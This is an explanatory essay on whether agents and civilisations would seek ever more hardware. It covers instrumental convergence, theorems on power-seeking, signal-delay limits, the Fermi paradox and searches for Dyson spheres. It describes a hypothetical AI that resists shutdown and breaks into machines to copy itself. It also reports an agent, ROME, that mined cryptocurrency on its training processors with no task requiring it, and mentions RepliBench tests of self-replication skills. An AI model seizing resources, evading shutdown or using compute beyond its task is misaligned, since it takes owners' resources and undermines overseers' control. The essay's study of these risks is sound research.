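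The limits are weaker for other kinds of decay. *Search for proton decay via p → e⁺π⁰π⁰ and p → μ⁺π⁰π⁰* (Abe, Abe and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimum lifetime of 7.2 × 10³³ years for decay into a positron and two neutral pions. For decay into a positron and an invisible particle, the minimum is 1.72 × 10³³ years, according to *Search for proton decay into a single charged antilepton* (2026). A larger detector, Hyper-Kamiokande, will start in 2028, according to *Ad Astra White Paper* (2026). After ten years of operation, it should be sensitive to lifetimes of up to 10³⁵ years, according to *Understanding the impact of nuclear effects on proton decay searches* (2026). If it finds no decays, protons might be stable or might have lifetimes too long for it to detect.

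If protons decay, and neutrons inside nuclei decay at a similar rate, repair can't preserve a fixed stock of matter. If these particles have a lifetime of 10³⁵ years, a kilogram of matter loses one about every 170 million years. The civilisation could work around the gaps at first, but only new matter could fill them, and any reserves would also be decaying. It could make new protons from energy, along with an equal number of antiprotons, but only if it had a store of energy that outlasted ordinary matter. Sandberg and Armstrong call the instability of matter "the ultimate common-mode risk", since no number of backups protects against it.

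The last particle of a kilogram would decay after about 62 lifetimes. Starting with the whole Earth would extend this only to about 119 lifetimes, and starting with all the atoms in the observable universe, to about 184. The total computation would also be finite. If the example machine's speed fell in proportion to its remaining matter, it would perform about 3 × 10⁶⁰ operations, as many as it would in one lifetime at full speed.

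## Why an agent that can get more hardware would be expected to

An agent is anything that chooses actions to get what it wants, such as a person, a civilisation or an AI system. Suppose an agent owns the example machine with 10¹⁵ bits of memory and could easily replace it with a thousand identical ones. The agent wants to solve the puzzle about friendships among 100 people, which takes one machine 40,000 years and a thousand machines 40 years. If the agent will live forever and doesn't mind waiting, it gets the same answer either way and has no reason to build the extra machines.

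The same is true of everything else the agent wants if it meets four conditions:

1. It has unlimited time, and nothing will destroy it.
2. It doesn't prefer earlier results to later ones.
3. None of its tasks needs more memory than it has.
4. It has no rivals.

An agent like this would eventually do everything a larger agent could, so it would gain nothing from more hardware. But if it fails even one of these conditions, it has a reason to get more.

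Suppose a disaster has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the agent each year. The agent then has a 96 per cent chance of surviving long enough to solve the puzzle with one machine and a 99.996 per cent chance with a thousand. If the puzzle involves 120 people, one machine would take 42 billion years and has practically no chance of finishing. A million machines would take 42,000 years and have a 96 per cent chance. They could also serve as backups, which would reduce the risk of the agent being destroyed.

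Impatience is a more direct reason to get more hardware. If an agent values a result 1 per cent less for each year of waiting, an answer in 40 years is worth two-thirds as much as an answer now, and an answer in 40,000 years is worth about 10⁻¹⁷⁵ as much. Even for a patient agent, some answers are only useful before a certain time. For example, it needs to know an asteroid's path before the asteroid arrives.

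More time also can't always make up for too little memory. The space hierarchy theorem implies that a machine of fixed size can't solve some problems, however long it runs.

Competition may be the hardest condition to escape. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, argues that competition for any resource, even memory space or attention, creates a strong incentive to expand the supply. The expansion creates new demands, so growth continues until it reaches the limits of physics and technology. The competitors can belong to the same civilisation, so a civilisation that is alone in the universe could still grow this way. If an agent stays the same size while a rival that started with equal hardware grows by 2 per cent a year, the rival will have about 400 million times as much after 1,000 years. The smaller agent might not mind being smaller, but it would have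 trouble defending its energy supply.

### Comparing a fixed machine with a larger one

Suppose one machine stays the same size while another doubles every ten years for a century and then stops, at 1,024 times its original size. The table shows the total work each has done, where one unit is the work the fixed machine does in a year.

| Years | Fixed machine | Growing machine | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
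| 100 | 100 | 10,230 | 102 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 931,830 | 932 |
| 1 million | 1 million | 1.024 billion | 1,023.9 |

More generally, if a machine grows to K times its original size and stops, the ratio approaches K. If both machines run forever, both totals grow without bound, and the fixed machine eventually reaches any total that the larger one reaches, though it takes about K times as long. An agent that cares only about reaching each total at some point should be indifferent between the two machines.

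An agent that wants as much computation as possible has a harder comparison to make, because both totals are infinite. Economists sometimes compare infinite totals by checking whether one moves ahead at some date and stays ahead. By this rule the larger machine is better, because it leads at every date after the first ten years and its lead keeps growing.

If the total energy is finite, both totals are finite too, and extra processors may add nothing. A thousand ordinary machines sharing the fuel supply of one use it up a thousand times as fast and do the same total work. Reversible machines are an exception, because they dissipate less energy per step when they run slowly. A thousand of them, each at a thousandth of full speed, could do the work of one at full speed on a thousandth of the energy. But protecting a thousand times as much memory from errors would use up some of the saving.

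With finite energy, an agent's total computation therefore depends mainly on how much of the available energy and matter it secures. Krauss and Starkman estimate that a civilisation that collected everything it could reach might erase about 10¹²⁰ bits, while one that converted a mass equal to the Earth's into energy could erase about 2 × 10⁹⁴. The first total is about 5 × 10²⁵ times the second, and the smaller civilisation can't close the gap by taking more time, because it runs out of fuel.

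### Resources as a means to almost any end

An agent with no interest in computation for its own sake might still want more hardware as a means to something else. Omohundro (2007) argues in *Paper on the Basic AI Drives* that advanced AI systems of any design will tend to acquire resources unless someone explicitly counteracts that tendency. He calls this and other such tendencies "drives".

*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) gives the example of a robot that wants only to play chess. It will resist being turned off, because then it could play no more games. It will want to improve its own software, because a better algorithm improves its play for the rest of its existence. It will also want more space, time, free energy and matter, since these help with almost any goal, and it has no reason to care whom it hurts in getting them. Omohundro concludes that, unless its designers are very careful,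 the robot will break into other machines to copy itself.

Omohundro expects such systems to become more consistent as they improve. An agent that preferred Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis would travel in circles, wasting time and energy. Other agents could exploit preferences like these to take its resources. A system that examined its own design would try to remove such weaknesses before anyone exploited them. It would come to behave like the rational agent in economics textbooks, which always chooses what it expects will best serve its goals.

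The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some intermediate aims would make success more likely for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that willpower might resist. Bostrom points out that people don't have a drive to fill in their tax returns, even though doing so helps with most of their other aims.

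Bostrom also considers an agent much like a civilisation with fixed hardware, a superintelligence with no competitors that stops at a modest level of resources, perhaps enough computing power to run its mind and a virtual reality. He calls the expectation that a superintelligence would stop there "entirely unwarranted". One might expect it because people gather far more than they need partly to gain status, friends and mates, and a superintelligence without competitors might not have these motives.

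He gives two reasons. First, an agent with mature technology could turn basic resources into nearly anything it valued. More hardware could make its mind run faster or longer, support additional lives, store backups or strengthen its defences, and these projects could easily use up more than one planet. Second, once the agent could build a probe that copies itself, expansion would take very few resources, because one successful launch could be enough to settle a large part of the observable universe, provided nobody else lived there.

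Even an agent that cared only about its home planet might use distant matter to build computers that work out better uses for the planet's resources, or to add another layer of defences around it. Each addition might help much less than the one before, but Bostrom argues that the agent could keep adding forever because more matter would keep getting easier to obtain.

Impatience wouldn't necessarily stop the expansion either. Suppose a new probe uses one unit of resources and brings in ten units after 100 years, and the agent discounts the future by 1 per cent a year. At launch, those ten units are worth about 3.7, which is more than the one unit used. For a launch 100 million years from now, the resources used and the resources gained are both worth almost nothing today, but the ratio between them is the same. The argument requires each return to come fairly soon after its launch. If the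 ten units took 1,000 years to arrive, they would be worth only 0.0004 at launch. Bostrom's probes avoid this problem as long as each one leaves from the edge of the settled region and only has to reach the next useful place.

Bostrom allows for exceptions. Expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks efficient space travel or can't turn raw matter into anything useful. An agent that starts late may find that others have taken everything within reach. An agent that isn't sure whether it has powerful rivals faces strategic problems that he admits nobody fully understands.

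The thesis also doesn't imply that intelligent agents are greedy by nature. Bostrom separately argues that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, including "renunciation of material acquisitiveness". A civilisation might value restraint for its own sake, but it wouldn't come to do so just by becoming more intelligent, and with most other goals it would have some use for more hardware.

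### What an agent loses by waiting

An agent that waits until it needs more hardware before collecting it will find that some of it is gone. The sun radiates about 1.2 × 10³⁴ joules a year, roughly 2,000 times as much as Dyson's hibernating society would need for all eternity, and almost all of this goes into empty space. A star like the sun shines for about ten billion years, so each year of delay wastes roughly a ten-billionth of its lifetime output. To save the fuel, an agent would have to take the star apart. Even a civilisation that wanted to use its energy slowly in the far future would therefore have a reason to take control of stars early.

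The expansion of the universe puts other resources out of reach. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) defines the affectable universe as everything we could still influence if we set out now at up to the speed of light. It contains about 20 billion galaxies, around 5 per cent of those we can observe. We see the others by light that left them long ago, but nothing we send out today will ever reach them. According to *The Expanding Universe* (2025), most of the galaxies in the Hubble Deep Field, a photograph of a tiny patch of sky, are already beyond our reach.

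The affectable universe shrinks every year. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, puts the relative loss at about one part in five billion a year, or roughly four galaxies out of 20 billion. Ord doesn't think this calls for haste, because the relative loss is what matters. A civilisation that delayed for a century would lose about one part in 50 million. If it could use that century to reduce its risk of ruin by one in a million, it would gain 50 times what it lost.

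Ord's argument supports a delay but not a permanent refusal. Over roughly the next 150 billion years, a civilisation that stayed at home would lose the chance to reach anything beyond its own group of galaxies. That assumes dark energy stays constant. If dark energy fades, the losses might slow or stop, and the civilisation would lose less by waiting.

### Aims that an agent can satisfy

An agent might not need galaxies if what it wants has a maximum. Suppose its satisfaction with h units of hardware is

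1 − 2^−h.

The first unit of hardware takes the agent halfway to its maximum satisfaction, the second to three-quarters and the third to seven-eighths. Each unit adds half as much as the last, so ten units provide more than 99.9 per cent of the maximum. If hardware is free, though, the agent still gains from every further unit, so a ceiling on its satisfaction is not enough to make it stop adding more.

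A constant cost is enough. If each unit costs c, measured on the same scale as satisfaction, the agent does best where the benefit of a little more hardware equals its cost. This happens at

h = log₂(ln 2 / c).

The table compares this agent with one whose satisfaction approaches its ceiling more slowly, as 1 − 1/(1 + h). The second agent stops adding hardware at 1/√c − 1 units.

| Cost per unit (c) | Units wanted, satisfaction 1 − 2^−h | Units wanted, satisfaction 1 − 1/(1 + h) |
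|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.001 | 9.4 | 31 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 29 | 32,000 |
| 10⁻³⁰ | 99 | 10¹⁵ |

The two agents want similar amounts of hardware when it is expensive, but when it is extremely cheap, one stops at 99 units and the other wants a thousand trillion. To predict how far an agent will expand, we would need to know both whether its satisfaction has a ceiling and how quickly it levels off.

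Bostrom expects the cost of hardware to keep falling. If it does, even the more easily satisfied agent might never stop adding more. The nth unit raises its satisfaction by 2^−n, so if that unit costs only 3^−n, the benefit always exceeds the cost. Costs seem unlikely to fall like this forever, because building anything uses some energy, but they could fall far enough for an agent with modest aims to expand a long way.

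One of Bostrom's examples is an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. It makes them quickly, but it can't be certain that it counted correctly or that every clip meets the specifications, so it checks. If there is a 1 per cent chance of a mistake and each independent check catches nine mistakes in ten, the chance of an undetected mistake is one in a thousand after one check and one in a trillion after ten. As long as the agent has nothing better to do, another check always raises its expected success slightly.

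A computer with fixed hardware could repeat the same check forever, but a fault might make it give the wrong answer every time. An agent would get more independent checks by building separate machines of different designs. It might also want guards in case someone took a paperclip. Even with a tiny goal, the agent could use any amount of hardware to become more certain that it had met that goal.

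A true satisficer wouldn't have this problem. The economist Herbert Simon suggested in 1956 that agents could accept any plan that is good enough, without looking for the best one. If the paperclip agent accepts a 99 per cent chance of success, it can stop before the first check. In the hardware example, a satisficer with the same threshold would accept seven units.

But it would also accept seven million. A satisficer has no reason to choose or avoid the larger plan. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) points out that a satisficer could meet its threshold by building a second, more powerful agent to pursue the goal, and that agent might expand without limit. To rule this out, the satisficer would need a further preference, such as choosing the acceptable plan that uses the least hardware. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives a similar exception,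 an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible.

### Theorems about seeking resources and power

Benson-Tilsen and Soares built a mathematical model to find out when an agent will take resources from places it doesn't care about. They divide the universe into regions. The agent acts in each region, and some actions need or produce resources. The agent values the final state of each region separately, adds these values and chooses the plan with the highest total.

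The argument relies on a "cheap lunch", a plan that uses only spare resources, doesn't permanently reduce them and produces something new. Solar panels are an example, since they take energy to build but later return it. If the agent doesn't care what happens in a region where a cheap lunch is available, at least one of its best plans takes resources from that region. If those resources would also let it do better elsewhere than it could without them, all its best plans take resources from the region. This is still true when the agent cares a little about the region, provided the gain elsewhere is greater than anything it could lose there.

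They illustrate this with a universe of bits. The agent wants as many bits as possible to be 1. It can burn a bit, which permanently ruins the bit but releases a unit of energy. It can then use that unit to change a 0 into a 1. Suppose region A contains 000, region B contains 101, and the agent cares only about A. Using A alone, it can burn one bit to change another, which leaves a single 1. If it burns all of B, it can turn A into 111.

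If the agent values each 1 in B at less than half as much as a 1 in A, it still burns all of B. If it values each 1 in B at between half and the full value of a 1 in A, it keeps the two 1s in B but burns the 0. So caring about B affects how much of it the agent burns, but the agent burns at least part of B in both cases.

This helps answer Tipler, who thinks that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity in peace. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that abundance elsewhere doesn't give an agent a reason to leave nearby resources alone. For that, it would need a reason to think that it would lose more than it gained by taking them. Others expect intelligent agents to trade and cooperate. In the model, agents do so only as long as they gain more from trade than they would from force.

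Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that their simple theorems will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. The model assumes that extra resources are never harmful and that the agent knows the consequences of every plan. It also treats the agent as separate from the universe it acts on, so it can't easily represent an agent that adds hardware to its own mind. Most importantly for fixed hardware, the agent is certain to take resources only if they let it do better than it could without them. An agent that met all four conditions for indifference could already get everything it wanted, so the theorem wouldn't apply to it.

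In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues studied what would be best for most goals instead of for one goal. Suppose the left path at a fork leads to one final outcome and the right path leads to a choice of three. If an agent's favourite is equally likely to be any of the four, there is a three in four chance that going right is best. They proved that in environments with certain symmetries, keeping more options open is best for most goals, and this usually includes not letting anyone switch the agent off.

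More memory keeps more options open. Ten bits have 1,024 possible final settings and 20 bits have 1,048,576. If an agent's favourite were a random setting of 20 bits, a ten-bit memory could match only about one favourite in a thousand. But agents' goals aren't random, because evolution, upbringing and training all favour some goals over others, and the favoured goals may need very little hardware. The 2021 theorems also concern agents that always choose the best possible action, which real agents don't. Turner and a colleague later extended the results to some imperfect agents, provided that small changes in their design can redirect them towards many different outcomes.

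In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow starts from the same point but reaches a more sceptical conclusion. He imagines an agent, Sia, whose desires are random, and asks which choices she is more likely than not to make. He finds that she will tend to leave less to chance, preserve her desires and choose options that give her more choices later. But he doesn't find that she is more likely than not to seek resources, improve her mind or protect her own life.

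One reply to Gallow is that his models contain no action that resembles acquiring resources, so they can't show whether Sia would take it. Part of his analysis also covers only a single decision, while resources are useful mainly for later ones. This reply seems right. Gallow finds that agents with random desires tend to favour actions that leave them more choices later, and getting hardware with many uses can be such an action. Still, he is right that random desires alone aren't enough to show that an agent would seek hardware. Getting it may leave the agent with fewer choices overall if it means giving up other options, such as a quiet life or the trust of its neighbours.

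David Thorstad, another philosopher, argues in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* that the leading theorems fall well short of establishing that AI systems would disempower humanity. The question of fixed hardware involves a much weaker claim, that an agent would acquire more hardware. It could do so by gathering unused rock and starlight, without taking power from anyone. We can expect this if the agent has some use for more hardware and would give up little to get it. The theorems support the inference from those assumptions to expansion, but whether the assumptions are true depends on the agent's goals and technology.

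### Evidence from AI agents

There is limited evidence so far about whether AI agents seek computing power for themselves. In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of tests of the skills an AI system would need to copy itself without permission. The best models of the time could set up rented computers with cloud companies but struggled to pass identity checks. The models were following instructions, so the results were evidence of ability, not motive. At the end of that year, a team linked to Alibaba described an experimental agent called ROME that used some of the processors provided for its training to mine cryptocurrency, though none of its tasks called for this. That looks more like resource-seeking, but the agent already had access to the processors, and mining produces money, not more hardware. It may have been pursuing resources as a means to some goal,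 or it may have found a familiar use for idle processors by chance while trying out its tools. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to test whether an agent takes extra computing power more often when its task requires it, and whether it keeps that power after the task is done.

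## Reasons a civilisation might stop expanding its hardware

Even an agent that could always use more hardware might find that each addition helps less, because signals take longer to cross a bigger computer. No signal travels faster than light, so each part of a planet-sized computer has to wait for data from the far side. The table shows how long light takes to cross four distances and how many operations the example machine, at 10¹⁸ a second, performs in that time.

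| Distance | Crossing time | Operations meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| A chip 3 centimetres wide | 0.1 nanoseconds | 10⁸ |
| The Earth | 43 milliseconds | 4 × 10¹⁶ |
| The Earth's orbit | 17 minutes | 10²¹ |
| The galaxy | 100,000 years | 3 × 10³⁰ |

These are the shortest possible times. Light travels about a third slower in a glass fibre than in a vacuum, and a question and its answer take two crossings.

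Sandberg measures the delay by dividing the time a signal takes to cross a system by the time the system takes for one basic step. For a human brain the ratio is about 1, because a nerve signal crosses ten centimetres in a millisecond and a neuron's cycle takes about as long. For a planet-sized computer whose circuits switch in a trillionth of a second, it is about 4 × 10¹⁰. A brain with that ratio would need more than a year to send a signal from one side to the other.

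Such a computer could still work as a single mind if it thought slowly. Sandberg calculates that a mind running at human speed could extend about 30,000 kilometres, more than twice the Earth's diameter, before delays began to slow it down. The computer could also delegate work to its parts, as the human brain does by leaving most perception and movement to fast local systems and using slower ones when necessary. Sandberg suggests that more levels of this kind could let much larger minds work as one.

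Distant hardware helps most with work that divides into large independent parts. Suppose a job takes T years on one machine, and K machines up to L light years away share it equally. Sending out the parts and collecting the results takes up to 2L years, so the whole job takes up to T/K + 2L years. The puzzle about friendships among 120 people takes one machine 42 billion years. A million machines scattered across the galaxy could solve it in about 242,000 years, including 200,000 years for messages to travel. They would not help with the 100-person puzzle, because one machine can solve that in 40,000 years, before a message could cross the galaxy.

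If each step of a job depends on the one before, adding machines doesn't speed it up, wherever they are, and fetching data from far away makes it extremely slow. A computer that had to fetch a number from the other side of the Earth's orbit before every step would manage about 43 steps a day. Distant hardware is still useful for backups, observation, and storing records that nobody needs in a hurry. Signal delay therefore limits the size of a mind much more than the size of a civilisation, which can consist of many minds that seldom communicate.

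### Computers the size of planets

Sandberg sketches three giant computers to show how size, density, heat and delay affect one another. One of them, Zeus, is a ball of diamond-like material 18,000 kilometres wide, with 1.8 times the mass of the Earth. If it were much larger, the pressure at its centre would break the bonds between its atoms. Builders could double the maximum width by halving the density, which would allow four times the mass but double the delay.

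Wiring takes up most of Zeus's volume. Each processor is 0.3 millimetres wide and has about 100 links, one of which goes to a remote part of the machine. Doubling a ball's radius makes room for eight times as many processors, but their long links also double in length, so those links need 16 times the space. At Zeus's size, the links take up about 2,200 times as much room as the processors. The processors form a shell only 1,350 metres thick around the cables.

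Heat is another problem, because a ball's volume grows faster than the surface that cools it. By Sandberg's formula, a solid ball that gives off one watt per cubic metre can have a radius of up to 170 kilometres before it reaches 1,000 kelvin, when molecular parts begin to fail. A ball of processors from 2026, each using two kilowatts and taking up a litre, could hold only two or three of them before reaching that temperature if it were cooled only by radiation.

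Zeus avoids overheating by running at 4 kelvin and erasing very few bits. At that temperature it can radiate only 10¹⁰ watts, enough for 2.6 × 10³² erasures a second. Sandberg gives it 5 × 10³⁷ processors, but by his own measurements only about 5 × 10²⁸ would fit. Each of those would perform a trillion steps a second but could erase only about 5,000 bits in that time, so all but about one step in 200 million would have to be reversible.

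Uranos is a swarm of solar collectors and computers that surrounds a star at the Earth's distance from the sun. Astronomers call this a Dyson sphere, because Dyson proposed it in 1960. Chronos is a ball of quark matter, far denser than an atomic nucleus, with the mass of 250,000 suns.

| | Zeus | Uranos | Chronos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width | 18,000 km | 300 million km | 200 km |
| Time for light to cross | 0.06 seconds | 17 minutes | 0.0007 seconds |
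| Erasures per second | 2.6 × 10³² | 7.9 × 10⁴⁵ | 7 × 10⁵³ |
| Sandberg's delay ratio | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 6.7 × 10¹⁴ | 3 × 10²⁰ |

Chronos is the smallest of the three, but it has the longest delays when measured in its own clock cycles, because its parts switch at the speed of nuclear reactions. Packing a computer more tightly doesn't reduce this kind of delay if the parts speed up by a larger factor than the distances shrink. Chronos may also be impossible. Without rotation, an object of its mass would become a black hole at any radius below about 740,000 kilometres, and Sandberg relies on extremely rapid rotation to prevent this.

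Uranos can erase about 3 × 10¹³ times as many bits a second as Zeus because it has a star's energy and a very large surface to shed heat, but a signal takes 11 minutes on average to travel between its parts. A larger shell would be colder and could erase more bits with the same sunlight. By Sandberg's formula, the best temperature is 6 kelvin, but a message would take 52 days to cross a shell that cold, and Sandberg thinks the shell would need far too much material. A civilisation therefore has a reason to keep each mind compact if it wants quick thought, and to spread out if it wants to erase as many bits as possible.

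### Why advanced civilisations might stay compact

*Against the Empire* (Ćirković, 2008) contrasts an "empire-state", which keeps spreading to collect resources, with a "city-state", which stays in or near its home planetary system and makes better use of what it has. Ćirković expects city-states to be much more common, partly because delay, noise and limited bandwidth make a large civilisation inefficient. He also thinks local energy would last a very long time, because a civilisation could get at least ten times as much energy from the gravity of a dead star as the star released by fusion.

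Ćirković's main argument is that advanced civilisations would lack the drive to spread that natural selection gave living things, because he expects them to consist of machines or digital minds that no longer compete to leave the most descendants. This would remove a biological reason for expansion, but not the reasons that Omohundro and Bostrom describe, which apply to agents with almost any goal. Digital minds could also evolve, since minds that copy themselves soon outnumber those that don't. Ćirković also defines an advanced civilisation as one that is already immune to most disasters, so he assumes away much of the need for distant backups.

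In *The transcension hypothesis* (2012), the futurist John Smart argues that civilisations keep moving their computing into smaller, denser and more efficient forms until they leave ordinary space altogether and end up in something like a black hole. He compares this to the growth of an embryo, in which many details vary but a few outcomes are nearly always the same. On this view, civilisations that stayed in ordinary space would be rare failures of development. If he is right, a civilisation's stray radio signals should reliably stop as it matures, and planets with signs of life should be scarcer in an inner ring of the galaxy, where the oldest civilisations would already have left.

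Smart's argument depends on civilisations developing as predictably as embryos, and astronomers have no other civilisations to compare with ours. Even if dense hardware is the best way to compute, a civilisation might still keep gathering matter. The information a black hole can hold is proportional to the square of its mass, so a civilisation that somehow computed inside one could quadruple its memory by doubling the hole's mass, while its signal delay would only double.

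In other proposals, meant to solve the Fermi paradox (the puzzle of why we see no sign of anyone else), expansion fails even for civilisations that want it. Ships travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could cross most of the galaxy in about 650,000 years, a small fraction of the roughly ten billion years its thin disc has existed. Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, suggest that exponential growth uses up resources faster than a civilisation can replace them. Fast-growing civilisations then either collapse or slow down before they fill the galaxy, or collapse soon afterwards. Their examples from Earth are Easter Island, where they say resource depletion contributed to a population collapse, and the !Kung San of the Kalahari, who have lived without exponential growth. They assume that civilisations elsewhere face similar limits.

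Exponential growth can't last, since territory grows at most as the cube of time. If a civilisation's frontier moves at a constant speed, its territory grows by 1 per cent a year after 300 years and by 0.1 per cent after 3,000. But the territory keeps growing, and even very slow expansion eventually fills a galaxy. A civilisation that advanced ten light years every 100,000 years would cross the Milky Way in a billion years.

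*Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening* (Wong and Bartlett, 2022) bases a similar argument on research about cities. A city's output and energy use grow faster than its population, roughly as the population to the power 1.2 for some measures, because people in larger cities have more contact with one another. In an equation based on this pattern, population becomes infinite on a particular date. The city has to make a major innovation before then to avoid collapse, and each innovation sets a new deadline. The time between deadlines is proportional to 1/N^0.2, where N is the population at the start of that period, so it halves whenever the population grows 32-fold.

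Wong and Bartlett suggest that the internet is turning the world into one giant city, which will eventually fail to innovate quickly enough and collapse, an outcome they call burnout. A civilisation that foresaw this could choose stability over growth, much like Mill's stationary economy, and would then have no wish to expand into space. Wong and Bartlett mention Bhutan, whose government tries to maximise "Gross National Happiness", as a possible example of this choice.

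The argument works only if the growth equation is right about cities, social contact causes the pattern, a connected planet behaves like a city, and alien societies behave like ours. Wong and Bartlett say they have no evidence yet that the hypothesis is true. Haqq-Misra and Baum point out that human population growth is already slowing, which is hard to reconcile with an equation that predicts ever faster growth. A stable civilisation could also send out a few probes without risking its stability.

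### One exception is enough

The usual reply to all these proposals is that a single exception could fill the galaxy. Gros explains in *Expanding Advanced Civilizations in the Universe* that even one civilisation devoted to expansion would have had plenty of time to settle everywhere. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) makes this objection to Haqq-Misra and Baum, since limits that stop only some civilisations can't explain why we see none.

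Suppose the galaxy has had 1,000 civilisations, and each had a 99 per cent chance of staying home. The chance that they all stayed home would be only 0.004 per cent. For an even chance that nobody expanded, each would need about a 99.93 per cent chance of staying home. If each civilisation contained 1,000 factions able to launch a self-copying probe, each faction's chance of ever launching one would have to be below about one in 1.4 million.

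This calculation assumes that they choose independently. A physical obstacle that made travel between stars impossible would stop everyone at once, so it would explain an empty galaxy much better than a common preference for staying home. Signal delay also affects everyone, but it doesn't stop a faction willing to found an independent colony.

Gros suggests that civilisations may not remain expansionist forever, so the galaxy might contain a stable population of them without being full. But colonies that lose interest in expanding leave the frontier to colonies that still want to expand. A civilisation could also keep expanding at its edge while each settled region stopped growing.

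Whether a civilisation stops expanding depends mainly on its own factions, though the restraint of other civilisations matters for the Fermi paradox. A civilisation could try to police its factions, and this might be practical at home, where every launch site would be within a few light hours. But if a colony 50 light years away broke the rules, the news would take 50 years to arrive and ships would take at least another 50 to get there. A colony growing by 2 per cent a year would be seven times as large by then.

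A civilisation that foresaw this might decide not to found colonies, since any of them could become a rival. Ćirković adds that forces large enough to control an empire could be turned against the people at home. These are good reasons for a government to stay compact, but a faction that wants to leave doesn't need to control anyone. Ćirković also mentions Parkinson's proposal that efficient city-states might restrain neighbours who try to build empires. The city-states would need sensors and perhaps weapons over a wide region to do this, so they would have to add hardware themselves.

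Factions could instead agree not to expand, which would remove the fear that a rival will do it first. They would need to detect launches and keep later generations from changing their minds. Digital minds might build the promise into their successors' goals, though nobody knows how to guarantee it would last. Wong and Bartlett cite the international moratorium on whaling as a successful change of course. Humpback whales have recovered even though some countries kept hunting whales, but a ban on self-copying probes could fail after a single launch. The factions might also prefer to divide the empty planetary systems among themselves, which would end the race and still give them all far more hardware.

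### Searching for waste heat

If civilisations have expanded on a large scale, astronomers might be able to detect their waste heat. A civilisation that uses a star's light for computing has to release the energy again, mostly as infrared radiation. Dust around a star also absorbs light and gives off infrared, so excess infrared does not prove that someone built a Dyson sphere.

Project Hephaistos examined about five million stars within about 1,000 light years, using three sky surveys. In 2024 it reported seven candidate Dyson spheres, all around small red stars known as M dwarfs. According to *Project Hephaistos IV* (2026), between 7 and 17 per cent of the energy from each candidate comes out as infrared. One natural explanation is debris from colliding planets or moons. But *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidate G* (2025)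 notes that debris discs around M dwarfs are extremely rare, and that discs around these candidates would be hotter and brighter than typical ones.

A dusty galaxy far behind the star could also produce the extra infrared. The WISE telescope, which supplied the infrared data, can't clearly separate objects less than about 6 to 12 arcseconds apart. If each star blends with anything in a patch 12 arcseconds wide, the patches around five million stars cover as much sky as about 200 full moons, so a few galaxies could easily line up by chance. Blain's 2024 estimate suggests that such galaxies are common enough to explain all seven candidates. Three of the seven have radio sources nearby, which may well be galaxies of this kind.

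*Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026) describes the nature of four of the original candidates as unclear and lists three new ones, for a total of ten. *Project Hephaistos III* (2026) presents new observations of all ten, and the fourth paper in the series presents James Webb Space Telescope observations of two of them. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) reports that a separate search by Contardo and Hogg found 54 candidates. Nobody has confirmed that any of these objects is artificial.

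If none of the Hephaistos candidates is artificial, and the search would have detected every Dyson sphere in its sample, then fewer than about one in 1.7 million nearby stars has a Dyson sphere, with 95 per cent confidence. The real limit is weaker, because the search could miss spheres that capture little of their star's light or are too cold to glow at the wavelengths it used. A search of about 100,000 galaxies, reported in 2015, found none that turned more than 85 per cent of its starlight into waste heat, but civilisations using a smaller share could have gone undetected.

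A civilisation with modest hardware would escape all these searches. The sun radiates about 4 × 10¹⁶ times as much power as Zeus, and Zeus would glow faintly at wavelengths more than 30 times longer than those WISE observed. A civilisation waiting for a colder universe might give off even less. Ćirković argues that efficient civilisations are hard to see, just as well-designed street lamps waste little light on the sky. But a civilisation that uses a whole star's energy must still give off that energy as heat, however efficient it is. He defines an advanced civilisation as one that uses all the energy of its planetary system, so it would be easy to miss only if its outer surface were very cold.

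Finding nothing is therefore evidence against large-scale energy use, but we can't tell from it whether other civilisations are restrained or absent. Suppose that before a search, someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that no civilisations are within range, a 30 per cent chance that there are only small ones, and a 20 per cent chance that there is at least one large one. The search has a 90 per cent chance of detecting a large civilisation and no chance of detecting a small one.

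| | Before the search | After finding nothing |
|---|---|---|
| No civilisations | 50% | 61% |
| Only small ones | 30% | 37% |
| At least one large one | 20% | 2% |

The first two possibilities both become more likely, but the ratio between them stays at five to three, and a more sensitive search for large civilisations wouldn't change it. To learn anything about restraint, astronomers would have to look for small civilisations directly. Haqq-Misra and Baum suggest starting in the solar system, since a slow-growing civilisation might still send out probes, and a probe up to ten metres long could be in the asteroid belt unnoticed.
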